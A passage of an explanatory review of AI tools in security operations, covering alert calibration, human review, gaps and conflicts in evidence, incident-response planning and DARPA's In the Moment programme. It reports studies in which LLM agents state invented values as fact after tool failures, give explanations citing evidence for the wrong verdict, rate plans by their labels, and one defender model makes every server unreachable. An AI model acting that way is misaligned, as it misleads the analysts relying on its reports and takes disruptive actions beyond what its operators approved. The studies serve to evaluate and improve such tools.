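| Share that the learning system had time to process | 99.7% | 63% |

The perfect score on CICIDS2017 covers only the 348 of 553 critical alerts that the system processed. If the classifiers rated the other 205 with the same 62.4% accuracy they had on critical alerts overall, accuracy across all 553 is about 86%, which is still a large improvement.

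The simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, and on CICIDS2017 the system processed only 10% of all alerts before the time ran out. It processed alerts in order of the classifiers' ratings, so a critical alert wrongly rated normal went to the back of the queue, although it was the kind that most needed a person. On UNSW-NB15, where the system could keep up, deferrals fell from 16 to 10 an hour as it learned.

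These tests used the dataset's answer key in place of an analyst, so ratings were immediate and never wrong. Real analysts make mistakes, and the system stores their ratings with no way to revise them. If an analyst rates an intruder's activity as normal, the system will apply that rating to every matching alert. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest having several analysts check a rating before the system stores it.

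### Fitting the display to the cost of mistakes

Even a calibrated probability can mislead an analyst who applies the wrong threshold. An analyst who sees a 12% chance of an attack may close the alert because it is probably harmless, although 12% is far above the thresholds calculated so far. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, a January 2026 proposal from two researchers at Ontario Tech University, would show analysts a calibrated probability, a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation based on how harmful each type of error would be. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the display recommends escalation once the probability reaches 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9.1%.

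The researchers simulated the results on UNSW-NB15 with two conventional classifiers. These are the figures for one of them, a random forest, with the cost of a false alarm set at 1:

| Escalate when | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score is at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Raw score is at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Calibrated probability is at least 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

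The proposed rule cut the cost to about a fifteenth of its level under the 50% rule with one classifier, and to about a sixth with the other. But these results come from a simulation, and no analyst saw any of the displays. The researchers assumed the 70% figure to represent analysts who trust raw scores too much, and the last row assumes that analysts follow every recommendation. So the simulation mainly shows that a lower threshold misses fewer attacks. It can't show how much calibration contributed, because the last row changes the threshold and the calibration together.

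One of the proposal's safeguards also has no effect. The display is supposed to recommend escalation for any highly uncertain alert, even one below the 9.1% threshold. But the researchers define high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, so every highly uncertain alert is already above the threshold.

A test with people has been planned but not run. In it, 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with the verdict alone, with raw confidence and with the proposed display. The researchers would count missed attacks and false alarms, time each decision and compare people's confidence with their accuracy. The test would also show whether analysts use the uncertainty label at all. The interviews by Rastogi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they would.

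### Is more human review always safer?

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, argue that it isn't. Two of them work for Daw Alfada, a company in Baghdad. In their model from September 2026, automated detectors flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless activity. Analysts review a random share r of what the detectors flag. They correctly confirm 90% of the attacks they review and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless cases. The final rates are:

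Detection = 0.984 × (0.90r + 1 − r)

False alarms = 0.143 × (0.05r + 1 − r)

As review grows from 12% to 100% of alerts, the false alarm rate falls from 0.126 to 0.007, but detection also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885.

Detection falls with more review in this model because software acts on every unreviewed alert, for example by blocking the address. A reviewer can then only cancel a response, and will sometimes cancel a correct one. In many SOCs, an unreviewed alert stays in the queue or gets closed. Detection is then 0.984 × 0.90r, which rises from about 0.11 at 12% review to 0.885 at full review. More review is safer in that case, even with the same imperfect analysts.

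Where software does act on unreviewed alerts, the right amount of review depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a wrongful response. The model assumes that 2% of activity is malicious. In 10,000 cases, moving from 12% to full review would let through about 17 more attacks but prevent about 1,170 wrongful responses. Leaving aside the analysts' time, full review is worthwhile if a missed attack does less harm than about 68 wrongful responses. That could easily be true if the response is to shut down a payment system, but probably not if it only blocks an unknown address for an hour.

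Aljumaily and colleagues' equations don't support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Both rates change linearly with r, so if each mistake and each review has a fixed cost, the total cost is always lowest when analysts review either no cases or all of them. An intermediate amount could be best if analysts became less accurate as their workload grew, but the model keeps their accuracy constant. The numbers are illustrative, and the researchers haven't tested the model against real incidents.

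The researchers acknowledge that a SOC can also do better than reviewing alerts at random. If it knows which alerts its software is most likely to get wrong, reviewing even a small number of them can prevent many of the mistakes.

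## What if the evidence is missing, conflicting or false?

Even a well-calibrated tool can get a case wrong if the logs behind it are incomplete or someone has changed them. Suppose an alert at 2:14 a.m. suggests that an intruder is on a file server. The tool searches the network log for large transfers out of the server between 2 and 4 a.m. and finds none. Three different situations could produce that result:

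| What really happened | Large transfers in the log | All the server's records, 2 to 4 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left the server | 0 | 1,200 |
| The network log never arrived | 0 | 0 |
| The intruder copied files and deleted the records of it | 0 | 1,196 |

If the tool counts all the server's records, not just those that match its search, it can tell whether the log is missing or nothing matched that night. The count won't reveal that an intruder deleted a few lines. To detect that, the tool needs a second record that the intruder couldn't access, such as the firewall's own count of outgoing data.

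If a log never arrived, a report of "no evidence of attack" is true but misleading. A useful report would state that the tool searched the server's own log from 2 to 4 a.m. and found no suspicious programs, that the network log contains nothing from the server after 1:50, and that data theft therefore remains possible. The analyst then knows to check the firewall before closing the alert.

How much an empty search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to find an attack. Write p for the probability of an attack before the search, and d for the chance that the search would have found a real one. If harmless activity never produces a match, the probability after an empty search is

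p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d).

If the probability of an intruder (p) is 4% and a search has a 90% chance of detecting one (d), an empty search lowers the probability to about 0.4%. If the log never arrived, d is zero and the probability stays at 4%. The missing log may even be evidence of an intruder. If this log goes missing on 1% of ordinary nights but on 10% of nights with an intruder, its absence raises the probability from 4% to about 29%.

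Logs can also go missing without an attacker deliberately removing them. *SherAgent* (2026) lists other causes, including faulty filtering of busy file logs, devices whose logs nobody collects and failed collection. Sometimes the records exist but the search uses the wrong term. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) describes a staff database that returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", although the server reported success both times.

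### How agents handle gaps

In *APTInvestBench* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues at Zhongguancun Laboratory in China gave eleven LLMs the same simulated attacks with different logs missing. The full set of logs contained enough evidence to establish 97% of the attackers' actions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the models, found sufficient evidence for 80% of these. The network logs alone contained enough evidence for 37% of the attackers' actions, so even a perfect investigator could not have established the rest.

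When the researchers removed the network logs, the share of provable actions that the models' reports supported fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the reports no longer supported 44 of the 124 findings they had supported before, even though the remaining logs still contained the evidence. Much of this loss may be ordinary variation between runs. According to the published counts, the reports also lost 21 of 81 findings when the researchers deleted only harmless background records.

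In another test, the researchers removed the evidence for one action in each of seven attacks. MiniMax-M3 then wrote 28 reports, and 21 didn't mention the action. But 18 of the 28 reports it wrote with that evidence intact didn't mention it either, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the omission.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better in one case that had only network logs. Its searches for two of the three starting alerts found no records. It didn't guess which programs had run on the computer, and it listed data theft as a hypothesis.

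A partial result can be more dangerous than an empty one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), funded by the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health, tested how two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded when tools failed during ordinary computing tasks. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, compared with 15% when the system denied access. Telling the agents never to invent values didn't help with partial data. Adding a second LLM, backed by automatic checks of the answer against the tools' output, reduced the 38% only to 32%, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

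In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found a similar pattern in six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models treated a result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of trials where nothing was wrong. Asking two of the models to check each result made no difference.

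### When the tools disagree

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, Northeastern University, October 2026) studies LLMs whose tools contradict each other. Four conventional detectors classified records of network traffic from a public 2017 dataset. Three labelled each record as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack, and the fourth reported only whether the traffic was unusual. The LLM received each detector's verdict and confidence but not the traffic data. It could give its own verdict or pass the case to an analyst.

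Zhang then made one, two or three detectors give the same wrong answer, for example that an attack was harmless. The detectors reported it with the confidence they normally report for correct answers. The main LLMs were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, small models from 2024, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models.

Qwen was right every time when no detectors were corrupted. Its accuracy fell to between 64% and 72% with one corrupted detector, and to 7% or 8% with three. These figures count every case passed to an analyst as an error. With one corrupted detector, Qwen accepted the false verdict only 2% of the time. Most of its errors were cases passed to an analyst, which takes the analyst's time but doesn't miss an attack. With three, it accepted the false verdict in about half the cases.

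The LLMs' explanations suggest that they counted how many detectors agreed instead of weighing the evidence. When they declined to decide a case with corrupted evidence, 94% of their explanations cited disagreement, even if three of the four detectors agreed. When they accepted a false verdict, 95% cited the number of detectors that agreed. Weighing the evidence would mean considering how often each detector is right and whether several could be wrong for the same reason, such as a shared faulty data feed. Llama also declined to decide 63% of a set of cases in which uncorrupted detectors disagreed, although a vote weighted by each detector's past accuracy got at least 99% of them right.

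Zhang's remedy is Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV). It ignores the detectors' stated confidence and takes a simple vote. It also compares the raw traffic record, which the detectors can't alter, with known examples, and gives each possible label a trust score:

trust score = distance to the nearest example of any other kind / distance to the nearest example of this kind

A record at distance 2 from the nearest known password-guessing attack and at distance 6 from anything else has a trust score of 3 (6 ÷ 2) for "password guessing". A score above 1 supports the label. If the vote is split or the trust scores contradict it, the case goes either to an LLM, which is given all this evidence, or to a fixed rule. The rule picks whichever of the two leading labels has the higher trust score, or passes the case to an analyst if neither score is above 1.

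The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The ranges cover two settings, one where the same detectors stayed corrupted and one where the corrupted detectors varied from case to case.

| Corrupted detectors | Qwen alone | CAV with Qwen | CAV with the fixed rule | Nearest known example alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 64–72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 29–34 | 91–92 | 100 | 100 |
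| 3 | 7–8 | 87–88 | 80–83 | 100 |

The fixed rule matched or beat the LLM until three of the four detectors were corrupted, and even then the LLM's lead was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Choosing the label of the nearest known example (last column) was always right, so consulting the detectors could only make either version less accurate. This is probably because the test records and the known examples came from the same few attacks. A SOC facing a new attack would not have a perfect check like this.

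Zhang therefore mislabelled 5% to 30% of the known examples, which reduced the accuracy of the nearest-example check to between 90% and 59%. With at most one corrupted detector, CAV repeated the check's mistakes even when all four detectors were right. Counting the check as a fifth vote worked better and kept accuracy at 98% or more. With three corrupted detectors, however, the five-way vote was right in only 7% to 27% of cases, compared with 52% to 81% for CAV with an LLM. The best method therefore depends on how many tools are corrupted, which a SOC usually won't know.

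### Citing the right evidence for the wrong answer

An earlier version of CAV gave the LLM more information, including a list of the traffic features that had most influenced one detector. The LLM adopted the corrupted label in 307 of the cases that this version sent to it. The trust score pointed to the right label in all 307, but in 88% of them the LLM's explanation cited the check as support for the wrong label. One explanation cited the check as favouring "harmless" when the score favoured an attack. An analyst who read those explanations would have had to look at the score itself to find the mistake. The fixed rule used the same scores and never adopted a corrupted label.

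Zhang later replaced the numbers with a plain statement of which label the check supported, and made the LLM repeat it before deciding. Qwen then got every case right, and Llama got at least 94% right. But Zhang made the change because of failures on the test data, and so treats the result as a hypothesis.

### False assurances and false alarms

In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao asked whether LLMs check reassuring evidence as carefully as alarming evidence. The task was code auditing, not alert triage. An LLM read one function from a program and decided whether it contained a security flaw. The study, supported by aSSIST University in Seoul, covered eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot.

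Each function came with notes in the style of a code-analysis tool. Some were true, while others wrongly listed a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The LLM could refute both kinds of false note by reading the code.

The model deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. With false alarms, its accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm made it look for the check, which was there. In a follow-up on seven other models, false assurances again swayed verdicts more than false alarms did. However, Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

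The model's ability to recognise false claims explains only part of the gap. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check every claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check unless asked.

One possible remedy is to tell the model to check the assurances it is given. Liu and Gao tried four ways of presenting the notes, and labelling each assurance as something "to verify" worked best. Detection of flawed functions despite false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On new functions, it rose only from 38% to 45% with the same wording, which could easily be chance. Picking the best of several prompts on one set of cases tends to exaggerate its benefit, and a SOC that tunes its tool on last month's alerts can overestimate the improvement in the same way.

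A separate checking step worked better. In one call, the LLM tested each claim against the code, and in a second, it judged the function with the refuted claims marked as false. On new functions, detection rose from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat and from 78% to 84% for qwen-plus, though the qwen-plus gain may be due to chance.

If LLMs treat alerts in the same way, a reputation service that wrongly labels an address harmless could do more damage than one that wrongly labels it hostile. A false assurance may also be harder to refute in a SOC, because the evidence against it may be in a log the tool hasn't searched.

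### Designing for bad evidence

A tool should record where each piece of evidence came from, what period it covers and who could have changed it. The ledger that Tsegai and colleagues built for AIDA preserves unresolved gaps in the evidence, but they haven't tested how analysts use it. Labelling evidence also doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the labels. In *OpenSec* (January 2026), Barnes, of Arc Intelligence, gave four LLMs simulated incidents with evidence labelled by source and trustworthiness. GPT-5.2 took 62.5% of its containment actions without first looking up trusted evidence about the target. DeepSeek 3.2 had the lowest rate of the four, at 46%.

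Some evidence is text that an intruder could have written, such as an email or a file's description. The tool should treat such text as an unverified claim. If a file is described as an approved update, the description shouldn't count towards closing the alert until a source outside the intruder's control, such as the company's change records, confirms the approval.

Decision-support systems should explicitly mark missing evidence. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash unusable results from simulated business systems. The model invented or passed on a bad value, or gave a false reason for not answering, in 14.1% of cases. Requiring it to begin with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" cut the rate to 0.9%. Every result in the test was unusable, so the study can't show how often the model would reject a good one.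 A status line also won't help much if the model can't detect that half the records are missing.

Ordinary software is better at finding such gaps. It can count a server's records and compare the times a log covers with the times the agent searched. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes that the software running an agent's tools should withhold a result that repeatedly fails an exact check, but attach a warning instead when the check might be wrong. For the file server, a fixed rule could keep the alert open until someone finds the network log or checks the firewall. The rule will also keep many harmless alerts open whenever a log fails for an ordinary reason, so a SOC would probably want to limit it to its most important systems.

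## Can AI choose a good response to an attack?

An analyst who finds an intruder on a file server has to decide how to respond, and the value of each action depends on her other actions and on which routes through the network stay open. Changing the stolen password achieves little if the intruder has a second account, and wiping the server's disk before copying it destroys evidence that might have revealed that account. The intruder can also react, for example by moving to another machine when she isolates the server.

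All 23 LLMs tested in *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also scored higher for finding problems than for planning how to fix them. Each model was given copies of the disks of ten computers that the researchers had broken into, along with a security product's alerts, and had to report what had happened and write a clean-up plan. Claude Opus 4.7, the best overall, scored 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning on nine of the computers, and refused to work on the tenth. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes some of the tested models, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

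A model can't plan a fix for a problem it hasn't found. That explains some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain one as wide as GPT-5.5's. Most of the weak plans were incomplete rather than wrong. Models would stop a malicious program and delete its file, but not replace the passwords it had exposed or check that normal services still worked. General written routines from an incident response team often helped, and raised GPT-5.4's planning score on one computer from 26% to 83%. A checklist can therefore fix many omissions, but it helps less when the defender can't carry out every step and has to choose.

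### The attacker's best remaining path

An attack graph is a map of the ways an attacker could reach a target. Each node is a position the attacker might hold, such as control of a workstation. Each edge is a step from one position to another and has a probability of success. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of completing it.

The defender picks a set of controls (security measures), s, that fits the budget. The attacker then takes whichever path offers the best chance, so the defender's risk is

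R(s) = the largest value of p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ over all paths to the target

where each p is the chance that one step succeeds with those controls in place. The defender's problem is to find the affordable s that makes R(s) as small as possible.

Suppose an attacker can reach a database directly from the internet or in two steps through a workstation. Patching the database lowers the attacker's chance of success on the direct path to 0.5. Training staff to recognise phishing lowers the chance of getting into the workstation to 0.6. Segmentation, which restricts traffic between parts of the network, lowers the chance of getting from the workstation to the database to 0.3. The attacker always succeeds at an unprotected step, and the budget covers two of the three controls.

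| Controls | Direct path | Through the workstation | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and segmentation | 0.5 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Patching and training | 0.5 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Training and segmentation | 1 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 1 |

Training and segmentation together make the workstation path very difficult, but the attacker then uses the direct path. Segmentation is the strongest single control, yet either segmentation or patching alone would leave the attacker's best chance of success at 1. Segmentation and patching together would lower it to 0.5, and adding training would not lower it further.

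Picking the two strongest controls happens to work here. But if patching left the attacker a 0.7 chance instead of 0.5, the two strongest would be segmentation and training, which leave the direct path open.

Checking every combination is easy with three controls, but 37 controls give about 137 billion combinations before excluding those that exceed the budget. Optimisation software avoids checking most of them by taking logarithms, which turn the product along a path into a sum that standard methods can handle.

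### How close do LLMs come to the best plan?

*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, August 2026) compared LLMs with such software. Malacaria and Zhang, who work at Queen Mary University of London and the University of Exeter, list no funder. They built seven attack graphs from documented kinds of attack and set three or four budgets for each, making 27 problems.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each received the graph, the cost of every control, and high, medium or low ratings for each control's effectiveness and for confidence in that estimate. The optimisation software used numbers instead of these ratings, and the LLMs were not given those numbers. A control rated high on both left the attacker a 0.1 chance of succeeding at a step, and one rated low on both left a 0.9 chance.

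The LLMs' plans were close to the optimum on the first four graphs in the table below, but clearly worse than the optimum on the other three. Graph size may not fully explain the difference, because the larger industrial graph has as many nodes as the cloud graph and twice as many paths, yet the LLMs did better on it.

The researchers also had ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 rate all the plans from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent) without knowing who had made them. The last column shows how well the ratings agreed with the calculated risk, where 1 means safer plans always got higher ratings and 0 means no relationship.

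| Scenario | Nodes | Paths | Controls | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial intrusion, small | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Ransomware | 7 | 2 | 37 | 0.58 |
| Industrial intrusion, larger | 15 | 12 | 16 | 0.73 |
| Compromised software supplier | 14 | 1 | 13 | 0.56 |
| Cloud abuse | 15 | 6 | 11 | 0.36 |
| Theft of payment cards from a retailer | 20 | 12 | 13 | 0.32 |
| Attack on a Kubernetes cluster (a system for running many applications) | 30 | 44 | 17 | 0.27 |

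The raters could usually tell a good plan from a terrible one. On average, they gave the optimal plans 4.82 and the LLMs' plans between 4.29 and 4.63. They gave plans made by picking the strongest controls first 3.55, and deliberately poor plans 1.76.

The LLM raters were much worse at recognising good plans on complex graphs. Of the four LLMs' plans, Claude's came closest to the calculated optimum but got the lowest ratings. On the largest graphs, Claude had chosen controls that were labelled as weak individually but worked well together, and the raters apparently marked the plans down because of those labels. A second LLM is therefore a poor substitute for calculating the risk, especially on a complicated network.

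The raters' scores also depended on whether they saw the graph. When Malacaria and Zhang replaced the names of the controls with numbers but kept the graph, the optimal plans still averaged 4.77, so the raters weren't just rewarding familiar names. Without the graph, the strongest-first plans scored highest, at 5.42, and the optimal plans fell to 4.31.

A SOC without an attack graph could ask an LLM to draft one. The four LLMs produced graphs that scored 7.6 out of 10 for faithfulness to the originals when given a description of the scenario, the controls and the number of nodes and edges. But the same LLMs scored the graphs, and a SOC wouldn't know the right number of nodes in advance.

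### A poor plan labelled "optimal"

The researchers then labelled the deliberately poor plans "optimal defender" and changed nothing else. The plans' average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44, from below "bad" to between "average" and "good". In 26% of comparisons, the mislabelled plan scored higher than the genuinely optimal one had under a neutral name.

The raters in that test had instructions to judge plans by how much they reduced risk. With vaguer instructions about strengths and weaknesses, the mislabelled plan won 43% of the time. This rose to 71% when the raters also gave numerical scores instead of choosing a category. A bad label had a smaller effect, lowering the optimal plans' ratings by 0.44 points. The raters showed no overall preference for plans labelled with their own names.

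If a SOC uses one LLM to write a response plan and another to check it, the SOC should therefore remove words like "recommended" from the plan first and tell the checker exactly what to measure. The plan's stated reasons may not help the checker much either. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), small models from the GPT-5, Qwen3 and Ministral families chose between drugs, policies and software. The factor a model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choice only 61% of the time.

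### What "optimal" leaves out

The software's plan is optimal only if the graph and its numbers are right, and Malacaria and Zhang say that defenders usually can't measure how effective a control is. Their model also assumes that controls work independently and that unprotected steps always succeed. In the database example, suppose the graph omits a supplier's remote login that offers another way in. The attacker's chance of success is then 1 whichever of the three plans the defender chooses.

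The model also lets the attacker try only one path. If the attacker can try both paths to the database and the outcomes are independent, patching and segmentation leave a 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 chance that the attacker reaches it. Adding training lowers this to 0.59, so training now helps.

Some of the LLMs' departures from the optimum may therefore have been reasonable. Under the hidden numbers, a control with high effectiveness and low confidence (0.3) ranks above one with medium effectiveness and high confidence (0.4), and a cautious defender might disagree. In the retailer scenario, raters who gave numerical scores consistently preferred Gemini's plan, which prioritised encrypting card data. The plan didn't give the best coverage of the paths on the graph, but encryption is a widely recognised protection against card theft. The researchers interpret the preference as outside knowledge overriding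 the model. It could also mean that the graph undervalued encryption.

When the numbers are available, LLMs may be more useful for writing the optimisation software than for choosing the plan directly. Malacaria and Zhang asked ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2 to write this software and ran each program on 36 random graphs. Every program found the optimum whenever it finished. With a limit of 25 minutes per graph, ChatGPT's program failed to finish on one graph and Gemini's on seven. On large graphs, the fastest program typically took about eight times as long as the specialists' software.

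All of these tests concern choosing controls before an attack. During an incident, the defender also has to decide the order of actions and revise the plan as new evidence arrives.

### Planning a recovery

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes an LLM system that plans responses to attacks. In a ransomware case, its plan is to disconnect the infected server, search for other infected machines, copy the server's disk, wipe it, upgrade the operating system and restore the data from a backup. The order matters because wiping the disk before copying it would destroy the evidence. On recorded incidents, the system's plans led to recovery up to 23% faster than plans from frontier LLMs.

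The same researchers, at City University of Hong Kong and Imperial College London, tested a more elaborate system in August 2026. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, built a small network of five servers and attacked it in three ways, compromising three, four or all five servers. Their system works as follows:

1. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers trained further on incidents and responses, reads the logs and estimates which servers the attacker controls.
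2. A conventional planning program simulates how the attack could spread along an attack graph and chooses which server to repair first.
3. The LLM proposes commands for that server.
4. The system tries the commands on a replica of the network (a "digital twin") and rejects any that don't work. It then updates its estimate and plans again.

To choose the order, the planner multiplies each waiting server's importance by its place in the queue, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the expected repair time. Suppose three servers have importance weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each repair takes ten minutes. Repairing them from most to least important gives a weighted delay of (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) × 10, or 12. The reverse order gives (0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3) × 10, or 21. The weights change as repairs proceed, and a server that links two compromised parts of the network can move to the front.

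The system fully recovered the network in about 90% of runs, with 50 runs for each attack. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro were all below 75%, although they had the same repair order to follow. Two earlier LLM systems reached 50% to 65%. One of them, from *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), generates several possible actions and picks the one least likely to be a hallucination.

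Gao and colleagues credit the replica for the higher recovery rate. A next step would be to give GPT-5.5 the same replica, since a larger model that could discard its failed commands might do as well or better. The researchers scored recovery on the same replica the system had used to test its commands, so a command that worked in testing was bound to suit the network it was scored on. But a real SOC's replica would differ from its network in ways nobody had noticed.

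The system's commands also took 15.1% less time to run than the frontier models'. This excludes the time spent planning, generating and testing the commands, which could easily be longer than the time saved. The researchers cite an IBM report in which 60% of organisations took more than 100 days to respond to and recover from incidents, so faster commands would barely affect the total.

### When the attacker keeps moving

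Barnes tested four LLMs on simulated incidents in which an attacker advances from a phishing email towards data theft while the model investigates. Each incident is limited to 15 steps. GPT-5.2 began containment after about four steps on average. It acted to contain the attack in every incident, and in 82.5% of them it took at least one wrong action, such as isolating a harmless computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 11 and made such a mistake in 45% of incidents.

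Much of that difference comes from the 37.5% of incidents in which Sonnet took no containment action. When it did act, it made at least one mistake 72% of the time. The scoring has no penalty for letting the attacker continue, so it can't show whether Sonnet's inaction was worthwhile. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, so their main problem was acting against harmless targets as well.

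*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested defenders against an attacker that could change its route. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, which sell security AI and cyber exercises. Claude Opus 4.6 played both attacker and defender on two practice networks, and the attacker had an hour to collect marked files.

| Computers the defender could protect | Files taken, 6-computer network | Files taken, 30-computer network |
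|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| All | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

On the smaller network, as in the database example, the defender blocked only one path. The defender secured one of two similar web servers within five minutes, and the attacker went in through the other.

The perfect scores in the last row are less impressive than they look, because the researchers counted only stolen files. On the larger network, the defender blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A defender could have got the same score by switching everything off. For a real company, losing access to every server might be worse than the attack, and whether a tool may cause that without approval is a separate question from whether it stops the attacker.

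The team also ran a longer exercise on a simulated company network, once with each defender. Opus 4.6 changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory-set passwords on the monitoring system. That system had recorded the commands containing the new passwords, and the attacker read them. The defence still slowed the attacker, who compromised 6 machines in about 12 hours, compared with 11 in about 4 hours when nobody was defending. The attacker again compromised 11 when the defender was alias2-mini, a smaller model. Four hours in, alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine by turning off password logins without setting up another way to log in.

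## Whose judgement should the tool follow when experts disagree?

Claude Opus 4.6 kept every marked file on the larger practice network away from the attacker, but made every server unreachable in the process. A law firm guarding its clients' secrets might accept that for an hour, but a hospital probably wouldn't. The firm and the hospital want different things from the tool, so testing its skill can't settle which of them is right.

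### Facts or priorities?

Suppose five analysts must each decide whether to isolate a file server that may have an intruder on it. Each estimates the chance of an attack and has a threshold above which isolating the server seems worth the disruption.

| Analyst | Estimated chance of attack | Isolates above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cara | 30% | 10% | Isolate |
| Dev | 30% | 50% | Wait |
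| Eli | 5% | 10% | Wait |

Eli hasn't seen a log that shows an unfamiliar program running on the server. When he reads it, his estimate rises to 30% and he changes his mind. Dev has already read the log. His threshold of 50% means he thinks shutting down the server would do as much harm as leaving an intruder on it. The others think leaving an intruder on it would do nine times as much harm as shutting it down.

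Datasets for training and testing AI tools often record one label per case, such as the majority's answer. Here the label would be "isolate", and Dev and Eli would both count as wrong. The votes alone wouldn't show that Eli lacked evidence while Dev had different priorities. A tool trained on the label would learn the majority's priorities as if they were facts about attacks. If the SOC hired three more people who think like Dev, the same evidence would get the label "wait".

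General-purpose LLMs have a related problem. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually train them with a single reward score, which can reflect people's preferences only on average.

A SOC can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking analysts for their probabilities and their estimates of the harm each option could do, as well as a verdict. The two kinds can overlap. Dev may have a high threshold because he believes the server takes two days to restart, which somebody can check. But if all five agree on how long the outage would last and whom it would affect, and Dev still wants to wait, seeing more logs is unlikely to change his mind.

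### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up its In the Moment programme for decisions like Dev's. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the programme's manager, Matt Turek, described difficult decisions as ones where trusted experts disagree, no choice is correct, and people must act quickly with uncertain information and conflicting values. He argued that the usual methods of testing AI don't work on such decisions because those methods need experts to agree on the answers first.

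DARPA took an alternative from medical imaging. Radiologists may disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the range of outlines that experts have drawn. If it falls within that range, they count the algorithm as comparable to a person. By that standard, "wait" would be an acceptable answer for the file server, since Dev chose it. But Eli's uninformed answer would also make "wait" look acceptable, so the value of the comparison depends on how good the experts' evidence was.

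The programme's hypothesis is that people will be more willing to hand difficult, high-stakes decisions to an AI if it can be aligned with them as individuals. The AI should be aligned with a person's decision-making attributes. DARPA's 2025 *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* describes an attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's difficult decisions. Examples include the expert's values, how much information they need before deciding, and how they handle uncertainty. There is no standard list of attributes.

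In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust narrowly as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. He contrasts the programme's focus on human attributes with the AI field's usual focus on technical measures such as error rates.

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) describes how the agency divided the work. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure people's attributes, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the algorithms, and CACI would run the evaluation. Two other organisations would advise on ethics, law and policy. Phase 1 covered battlefield triage, where a medic decides which casualties to treat first.

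### Measuring how someone decides

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach used by Soar Technology's researchers. Participants fill in psychological questionnaires, then work through scenarios containing difficult choices, called "probes". In one probe, a medic has two casualties and five courses of action. Choices that favour the casualties most likely to survive score high on an attribute for saving the most lives, and choices that favour the most critically injured score low. Another attribute measures how much weight the medic gives to patients' quality of life after treatment.

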